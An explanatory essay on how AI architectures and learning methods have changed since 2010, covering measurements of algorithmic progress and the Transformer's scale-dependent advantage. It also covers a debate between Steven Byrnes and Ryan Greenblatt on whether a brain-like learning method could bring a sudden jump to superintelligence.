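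Human researchers have the same difficulty, and they found the Transformer anyway. The larger model in the original 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using about 2 × 10^19 operations, and beat the best previous English-to-German translation systems by a clear margin. Each of the final runs by Liu and colleagues, a university group working with LinkedIn, used roughly 30 times as much computation, so AI research teams can already run the kind of test that first showed the Transformer's promise. The 2017 test couldn't show that the design would keep improving over the next ten-thousandfold increase in computation. People learned that in stages, by paying for a larger run each time the last one had worked. An AI system could do the same if it controlled a large enough computing budget, but not if its experiments had to stop at 20 million weights.

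## How much has the design of AI systems changed from one generation to the next?

Since 2010, the leading language systems have switched once to an entirely new learning method and once to a new network design, which the whole field adopted. Most of the other changes were of degree 2, meaning developers kept the network but trained it differently. The switch in network design produced the largest single efficiency gain researchers have measured. AI progress has sped up a great deal since 2024, but developers have not disclosed a comparable design change in that time.

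### The main changes since 2010

Most language models in use in 2010 were tables of probabilities, which developers calculated by counting how often each word followed the few words before it. Over the next few years, neural networks that learn by gradient descent replaced these tables. Image recognition made the same switch after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the field's main contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by hand. The switch from counting words to adjusting weights changed how language models acquire their abilities, so it was a change of degree 4. Even so, language researchers kept the task of predicting the next word.

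Early neural language models were mostly recurrent networks. The LSTM, a 1997 version with gates that control what its memory keeps, became the standard in the mid-2010s. In 2017 the Transformer dropped recurrence. This was a thorough change (degree 3), but developers still cut text into tokens, represented each token as a list of numbers and trained by gradient descent. Some components also carried over. In January 2017, five months before the Transformer appeared, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put a mixture of experts between LSTM layers, and developers later used the same idea inside Transformers.

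General pre-training is harder to classify. In 2016, a translation network learned from pairs of translated sentences. In 2020, GPT-3 learned by predicting general text and could then translate when given a few examples in its prompt. Someone who already studied text prediction would see this as the old training on far more text, a change of degree 2, while someone who built translation systems would see a new way of acquiring the ability, which is closer to degree 4.

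Two later changes added RL on top of pre-training. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had people rank answers, trained a second network to predict their preferences, and used RL to train the model to give answers that the second network rated highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In 2024, OpenAI used RL to train o1 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that this improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though each answer takes more compute to produce.

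State-space layers, which keep a summary of fixed size, need little computation on long texts but can lose an exact name or number from many pages back. Developers therefore usually combine them with some attention layers. Jamba, a hybrid that AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Recurrence has also returned to some extent. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) presents a modernised LSTM as competitive with the Transformer, with computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Anthropic states that all current frontier models use the Transformer, but some of these could still be hybrids, because a hybrid also contains Transformer layers.

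| Years | Change | What developers kept | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | Tables of counts to neural networks | Next-word prediction | 4 |
| 2012 to 2016 | Simple recurrent networks to LSTMs | Reading token by token, gradient descent | 3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | LSTMs to Transformers | Tokens, text prediction, gradient descent | 3 |
| 2018 to 2020 | Training for one task to general pre-training | The Transformer | 2 to 4 |
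| From 2021 | Mixture of experts in large Transformers | Attention, the learning method | 2 to 3 |
| 2022 | Human feedback | The network and its pre-training | 2 |
| From 2024 | Long chains of reasoning | The network and its pre-training | 2, moving toward 4 |
| From 2024 | Hybrids with state-space layers | Some attention, the learning method | 3 |

Text prediction appears throughout the table. Since 2018, developers have added stages on top of it but have not replaced it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

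### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers compare such different changes by estimating how much computation each one saves. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the computation, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. These estimates rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls predictably as developers add weights, data and computation (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). The curve is a power law, so it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

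Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had the publication date, the number of weights, the amount of training data and the loss on a standard collection of text. They then fitted a curve of the form

L = A / (N·g)^α + B / (D·h)^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants, and g and h are multipliers that grow exponentially with the publication year. If newer models do better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fitted multipliers grow quickly. Their growth rate is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

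By this estimate, the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, that is an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it contributed more. For instance, Ho and colleagues attribute about 93% of the improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, and only 7% to better algorithms.

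The total of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The effects of new methods and larger budgets are also hard to separate in the study, because developers usually introduced them together.

The estimated gain from the Transformer depends heavily on the form of the curve relating loss to scale. Ho and colleagues found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. But they assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They also cite a direct comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less computation.

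### Why the Transformer's lead could look small

The Transformer's lead over the LSTM depends on how large the networks are and how much text they read. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared the two designs using the same data and context length. For tokens near the start of a passage, LSTMs predicted as well as Transformers with the same number of weights. After roughly a hundred tokens, the LSTMs stopped improving, while the Transformers kept improving to the end. A Transformer can access any earlier token directly, whereas an LSTM has only what remains in its memory.

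On passages of 100 tokens, the LSTM and the Transformer would have been nearly tied. On passages of 1,000 tokens, the Transformer has a clear lead on average, because 90% of the tokens come after the point where the LSTM levels off. Larger Transformers also benefited more from the earlier text than small ones did, so a test with small networks would have understated the lead even on long passages.

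Gundlach and colleagues measured how this lead grows in terms of computation. They trained both designs at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and fitted a power law to each:

R = c · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, c is a constant, and R is the loss above the minimum that remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast R falls as compute grows, and it was larger for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring R down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

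These figures allow a rough calculation. With the Transformer's exponent of 0.093, going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times more computation. For the LSTM, the same improvement takes about 100 times more, which implies an exponent of about 0.067. The Transformer's gain is then

gain = k · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ k · C^0.28

where k is a constant and C is the LSTM's compute. The gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation, so a researcher who measures it once, in a small trial, gets a correct number that is far too low for a large model.

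Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain at 2017 scale was a factor of about 77. A forecaster who extended the LSTM's curve in 2016 would therefore have greatly overestimated how much computation would soon be needed to reach a given loss. Most engineering knowledge about tokens, optimizers and training data carried over to the Transformer, so the change in architecture was a much smaller discontinuity for the engineers who had to train the new networks than for forecasters.

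### One large gain and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues also tested the period's smaller improvements, including newer activation functions, better ways to mark word order, and better optimizers, by removing them one at a time from a small Transformer. Most gave a less than twofold gain. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Undoing the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 barely altered its exponent, which suggests that those changes help about equally at different scales.

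For a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 since 2012. Apart from rounding, this is the product of three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. All the other changes in the calculation, including mixture of experts, account for a 2.6-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer contributed 72%, Chinchilla 16% and everything else 12%.

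The factor of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. If the largest test run used 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, it took about 10^17 operations, so the curves extend more than 100,000 times beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the Transformer and Chinchilla together still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have much more practice scaling up Transformers than LSTMs, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM. An earlier study of speech, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also found a steeper curve for Transformers, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

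This breakdown leaves out better training data. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) combined the public model recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. For models trained with 10^19 operations, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave 3.7. Both the oldest recipe, GPT-2, and the newest, OLMo 2, are Transformers. The result may exaggerate the value of data for frontier models, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han also argue that compute-equivalent gains do not capture the main benefit of the newer recipes, which made larger compute budgets usable by keeping large training runs from breaking down.

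Small changes can also improve a very old network. Ho and colleagues describe in their 2024 study how Andrej Karpathy cut the error rate of a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits by 60%, by updating the way it was trained while keeping its size the same. Progress elsewhere in computing also seems to come mostly in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, quotes Katja Grace's review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two other areas, in which she found mostly incremental improvements that form a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace warned that these areas were probably not typical, since people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

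However, a smooth curve doesn't prove that researchers are making steady discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Efficiency relative to the LSTM can keep rising for years after the last invention, simply because larger compute budgets get more out of the Transformer. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual model misspecified, since that model treats capability as algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute.

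In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of new methods from that of a larger computing budget, and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains its new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its methods from the year before would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. The company then trains a smaller model with the new methods and last year's budget of 10^25, and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it. The gain at constant scale is therefore 2.5 times, and the rest comes from the larger budget. Davidson asks AI companies to publish such comparisons.

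### The acceleration since 2024

Loss on text can't capture what RL adds, so newer studies use benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then split each model's ability into two parts:

ability = k · ln(F) + b

An AI model's ability can be modelled as k ln(F) + b, where F is the training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in the same way within each generation. Across them, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

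The estimate of sixfold a year is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. One Llama generation gives about fourfold and another about twentyfold. Six years at sixfold a year would multiply to about 47,000, whereas Patel and Han's two gains multiply to only 44. Part of this difference is real, because frontier models had reinforcement learning and far larger budgets. But the sixfold figure also relies on the assumption, made for lack of data, that algorithms help equally at every scale, which is not true of the Transformer.

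Ho, Denain and colleagues call the rise of reasoning models a "paradigm shift". Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models, which were a change of degree 2. The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the fitted acceleration begins in April 2024, five months before o1 appeared. But the method isn't precise enough for a gap of a few months to be strong evidence against it.

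In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use a lot of it.

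The 2024 study, in which compute contributed more than algorithms did, doesn't necessarily contradict this. It measured only pre-training, and it covered a period ending in 2023, after a decade in which training budgets had grown a millionfold. It estimated that frontier models at the time used about 10^25 operations. The Claude models that Kaplan describes therefore used less than ten times as much, so larger training runs can't explain most of their advantage. The largest models may be exceptions. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more.

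"Algorithmic progress" covers everything that makes a training run more productive, from cleaner data to a new network design. Kaplan's statement is therefore compatible with a long series of degree 2 changes or with a degree 3 change that Anthropic has not disclosed.

Published loss curves show when something changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. Since early 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster. On the company's own test text, it was 0.279 for three Sonnet models from 2024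 and early 2025, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

A better network design would produce a bend like this, but so would better training data or much larger training runs. Kaplan's figures make larger runs a less likely explanation for at least some of the Claude models. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact in OpenAI's curve, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. The similar bend in Anthropic's data makes an artifact less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish better training data from better design.

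### How good a base rate is this?

Companies usually keep training details secret for competitive reasons (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), so a frontier model's design may become public late or never. A year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ho and colleagues could say only that it was rumored to be a mixture of experts. Most experiments that compare designs directly use small models, and the Transformer's scale-dependence is a good reason not to trust them on this question. The table above is therefore most reliable for the years before about 2020, when the leading laboratories still published their designs.

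Large changes have also been too rare to give a precise rate. Two took over the whole field between 2010 and 2026, the switch to neural networks and the switch to the Transformer. If such changes arrive randomly at a constant average rate, two in 17 years is compatible with anything from about one every two years to one every 70 years, at 95% confidence. Starting the count in 2015 would leave only the Transformer, and including reasoning models would raise the total to three. The rate has probably not been constant either, since research budgets have grown enormously.

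From one model to the next, developers have nearly always kept the learning method and usually most of the network, because this lets them reuse their code, data and experience. If AI systems take over the same work with the same incentives, most of their immediate successors should resemble them. The record is a weaker guide to later generations, because small changes add up. A language model of 2026 shares little with one of 2010 except the task of predicting text.

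The record also contains only the designs that people noticed and had the resources to test. Small trials would have screened out any design that is better only at large scale, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues also raise. The small number of past changes may therefore be due as much to how people searched as to how many better designs exist.

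## Is there a much better learning method waiting to be found?

The human brain is a general learning system that works, and nobody has built a machine that learns the way it does. Some researchers therefore expect a change of degree 4, a new learning method, even though developers have kept text prediction by gradient descent for more than a decade. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in detail that the change will be sudden. He predicts that a small group with little computing power will find a far better method than the one LLMs use, and will reach superintelligence within about two years of its first impressive results. ("Foom" is slang for such a leap.) Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered him at length in the comments and expects a slower transition that more people would see coming.

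### The cortex as proof

Byrnes points out that groups of people can found companies and build them up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without help from any other kind of mind, while LLMs still need people to step in, assign tasks and keep a project on track. He expects LLMs to keep needing this help however much developers improve the training and the harness, because he thinks they are the wrong class of algorithm.

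Byrnes points to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that a better class exists. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design must also be fairly compact, because it has to fit in the genome, whose three billion letters hold at most 750 megabytes at two bits each, and that covers the whole body. Evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

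He thinks the main difference lies in imitation. An LLM trained on a phrase in some context becomes more likely to produce it there, whereas a person who hears something baffling usually tries to work out what it meant. Children can even learn what nobody has shown them. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to copy, created a sign language with its own grammar. An LLM trained from scratch on text without any grammar would never start producing grammatical sentences.

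The cortex shows that another learning method exists, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple, or that a simple method would be quick to develop. Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complex than an LLM. He also points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's models took many years of research. Byrnes replied in July 2026 that the long series of LLM improvements happened because LLMs depend on huge amounts of data and computation, and that a brain-like system wouldn't. Patel and Han found that newer data helped small models more than newer recipes did, which fits Byrnes's explanation of LLM progress. His claim about brain-like systems is still a prediction.

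Some of the human advantage also comes from what people already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then redrew it so that ladders, keys and monsters were unrecognizable. People took less than two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the redrawn version. An AI that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge to help it with either version. But this doesn't explain how people acquired that knowledge in childhood. A twelve-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while a frontier LLM is trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The child has also had years of sight and touch, which no text corpus contains, although people born blind grow up with ordinary intelligence.

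### Would one gaming chip be enough?

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics chip (GPU) could train a brain-like AGI (an artificial general intelligence that learns by methods like the brain's) from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that the training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his estimate implies less than about 2 × 10^22, which is under a tenth of what GPT-3 needed.

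A single gaming chip might take many months over this, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the run would take

2 × 10^22 / (10 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^6 seconds

or about 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

The guess depends on how much computation the brain does, and estimates of that vary widely. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that modelling the brain's main mechanisms takes roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Twenty years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain would do between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^25 operations while growing up. Byrnes's budget is close to the bottom of that range. The top is within a factor of two of 10^26, the figure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. If the top estimate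 is right, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could still need a large data centre.

Existing methods that learn from little experience tend to use a lot of computation on it. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a model of its surroundings and then practises inside that model. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without any human examples. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, plans with a similar learned model, and its average score on a set of Atari games beat the human baseline after two hours of play per game. Both systems need less real experience because they generate imagined experience, which takes computation. Nobody has shown a general method that cuts both data and computation a thousandfold, which is what Byrnes expects of the next one.

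Greenblatt mainly disagrees with Byrnes about where the new method will first work. Early versions of an algorithm are usually wasteful. He imagines one that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. On Byrnes's budget, that would be 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4, which only a frontier company could afford, not a small group. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with far more hardware will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

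Byrnes expects researchers to remove most of the waste earlier, while the method still looks irrelevant. He sees little reason to run a year-long training job when researchers could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then run the same job quickly. A small group with no other choice would do this, but a company that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips has less reason to wait and may prefer to scale up a wasteful version as soon as it does something useful.

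### From first results to superintelligence

Once the new method does anything impressive, Byrnes thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. In the AI 2027 scenario, where LLM-based systems drive an intelligence explosion, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. At the low end of Byrnes's estimate, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week. He is much less sure when this will begin, and says "probably 5 to 25 years".

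The number is low because Byrnes starts counting late. Nobody will pay much attention to a new method until it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do so much that most of the work will be done by then. An LLM gets human knowledge quickly by imitation, but it is unclear how to go much further. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding through its own learning, as AlphaZero did in board games, and he thinks any obstacle that could stop it above human level would have stopped it below that level too. Once it passed human level, developers could easily improve it by adding neurons, speeding it up, copying it, and merging what the copies have learned. If they got stuck, they could consult 100,000 papers on how the brain works in detail.

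Greenblatt agrees that gains above human level would come easily, but disagrees that useful results would only start late. He argues that incomplete versions of the method will come before the complete one, and that developers may combine them with LLMs, making them part of existing trends. He adds that engineers need not use imitation as sparingly as the brain does. They could use 10^26 operations, 5,000 times Byrnes's figure for all of training, to train a brain-like system to imitate the best available data, and so get useful results earlier from a weaker algorithm.

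Byrnes replied in the thread that imitation would get in the way. He argued that if a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob says in the same situation, she would probably understand less. Greenblatt answered that people clearly learn from other people, whatever the process is called, and that LLMs trained on random code get better at many other things. Greenblatt's argument is stronger on the engineering question, because he needs only one useful way to combine imitation with another learning method, and developers have already found one for LLMs by adding RL after imitation. But he can't show that the combination would work equally well for an algorithm nobody has seen.

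Another commenter supported him by arguing that evolution improves brains through small steps that each have to be useful. If the human algorithm arose that way, partial versions of it should be useful too. Someone replied that engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a finished engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. The comparison fits a team that reverse-engineers the cortex, but it fits less well if researchers reach the algorithm by improving existing AI, since they would discard anything that didn't work along the way.

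### How long did the human range last in Go?

AlphaZero is Byrnes's favourite analogy, so Greenblatt looked at how quickly its close relative AlphaGo Zero passed through the range of human skill. He measures skill in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread, among perhaps 100,000 to a million Go players. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the system went from about the level of the thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SD with a little under three times the computation, or roughly 4 SD for each tenfold increase.

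Greenblatt thinks this figure is too high. Progress within one training run can look faster than progress between well-designed runs of different sizes. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was also larger and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. He estimates 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase in computation for Go, and expects only about 1.2 SD when general AI systems match top humans.

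He places a skilled player about 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman one about 7.5 SD above it, 3 SD beyond the best human. The gap is 5.5 SD. If each tenfold increase in computation adds s standard deviations, crossing the gap takes

10^(5.5/s)

times as much computation. The table works this out for three values of s. The third column assumes that the first skilled system trained on ten chips, and that later runs last equally long. The fourth assumes instead that it already used the largest cluster available, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use.

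| SD per tenfold increase | Extra computation | Chips needed, starting from ten | Years needed, starting from the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 240 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 560 times | 5,600 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 380,000 | 4.6 |

The choice of s changes the answer by a factor of about 1,600, but the amount of hardware on which the method first works may matter more. Suppose a basement group trains a skilled system on ten chips. Even in the bottom row, the largest AI companies already have enough hardware to complete the passage, so the delay could be as short as the time they need to hear about the method and copy it. If the first skilled system needs the largest cluster in the world, the passage takes more than a year even in the top row, unless the system speeds up research itself. AI systems in the middle of the human range would be in use throughout that time.

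Go is only one game, with fixed rules and a perfect simulator, so none of these rates may apply to general intelligence. The history of Go programs also partly supports both sides. Programs needed many years to get through the human range, and some that relied on imitation and human rules of thumb played quite well before AlphaGo. Byrnes accepts that, and compares LLMs to those older programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this comparison, LLMs would first automate a good part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best people over a year or two with vast computing resources. That is a sharp change by most standards, but a small project without those resources couldn't produce it.

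### A break that needs no self-improvement

Byrnes's sharp break doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. To explain why, he uses a rough formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion from LLMs usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will multiply the effort even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to drop when someone finds the right paradigm, so that the same few researchers would then make fast progress. At some point the new systems would become good at AI research, but he thinks this would only cut a little off the end of an already short period.

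If Byrnes is right, LLMs don't start the loop. People discover the new method, using LLMs as research tools like Google or the programming library PyTorch. The large change in design, from LLMs to a brain-like system, comes before any self-improvement. Later systems might share the first brain-like system's design, since the gains Byrnes lists above human level come mostly from size, speed and copying. Someone comparing one year's LLMs with the next year's superintelligence would still see a sharp change in architecture.

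Byrnes doubts that LLM agents will make the discovery instead, and he isn't sure he would care if they did, because his subject is what happens afterwards. But it matters a lot for whether an AI's successor would resemble it. If an LLM finds the method, then an LLM has started the loop, and its successor is a different kind of machine.

His own estimate of the compute needed for training makes that outcome more likely than he allows. Automated architecture search struggles mainly because small trials are misleading and a fair test of a new design takes an enormous training run. If a complete run took ten chips for three weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could test 10,000 candidates at full scale in that time. An AI that was only moderately good at choosing ideas might then succeed. But if training takes so little compute, it is also a little harder to explain why nobody has found the method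 already, since so many people could have tested it.

### What the Riemann proof changes

Byrnes argues that a better paradigm could exist even though nobody has found one yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive years after they become possible, but says that some have, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had resolved despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a solution can be hard to find without being complicated, and that many proofs look elegant once found.

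The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend it to the other complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Some zeros are easy to locate. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted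 the proof.

The answer was not simple, even after it had been shortened a great deal. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collects the first reactions, including the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that five days after the announcement Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. This gives Byrnes some support, because the length of the first solution turned out to be a very poor guide to the length it needed. But the shorter version still adds 76,000 lines to Lean's existing library of mathematics. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had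 reached 265 pages and still left thirteen of its steps as unproved assumptions, to be filled in from the code.

Byrnes's argument needed the Riemann hypothesis only as an example of a problem whose difficulty is little guide to the size of its answer. It has not so far proved to be an example of a simple answer, though someone may yet find a short proof, but it was a rather good example of a sudden one. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the hypothesis, although Claude did raise the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week before. Three months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a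 comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that a week before the announcement forecasters still put the date at 2035.

Events in the same months can also support Greenblatt's side, because weaker results did come first. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, besides the August bound, AI had proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where they should be. When someone asked him the evening before the announcement whether a full proof was still several years off, he advised against being sure of such things any more. Some people took the early results as a warning, but most forecasters missed it. A new learning method could also arrive after visible precursors that few people recognise as such.

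Byrnes's claim that LLMs are research tools like PyTorch is the one the proof weakens most. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, which began in an easier setting and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, by his account, Claude made a suggestion that proved crucial, which no software library has ever done. But Alpöge guided the work for months, and Byrnes says LLMs will keep needing this kind of outside help. The 377 October results that OpenAI released fit Byrnes's view less well. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine's report, notes that most of them came from a single prompt.

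Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including the improvement of AI. A new learning method can be tested in that sense, but only by training a model, as with a new network design. How well those methods would work for finding a new learning method therefore depends on how much computing a fair test takes. It would take the least if Byrnes is right about gaming chips.

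### What LeCun and Sutskever think is missing

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, has argued for years that LLMs lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He has also given a mathematical reason to distrust text that a model produces one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

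(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. The formula follows from its assumptions, but they don't describe current models, which often notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning models get better results from longer chains of thought, the opposite of what the formula predicts. With an outside checker such as Lean, a model can discard attempts that fail the check and keep going for millions of lines.

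LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns part of a scene into a list of numbers and predicts the list for a missing part, rather than predicting every pixel. V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained it on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict the effect of an action. To plan, it predicts the results of various sequences of actions, picks the sequence whose result is closest to a picture of the goal, carries out the first step and plans again. Using it, robot arms could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

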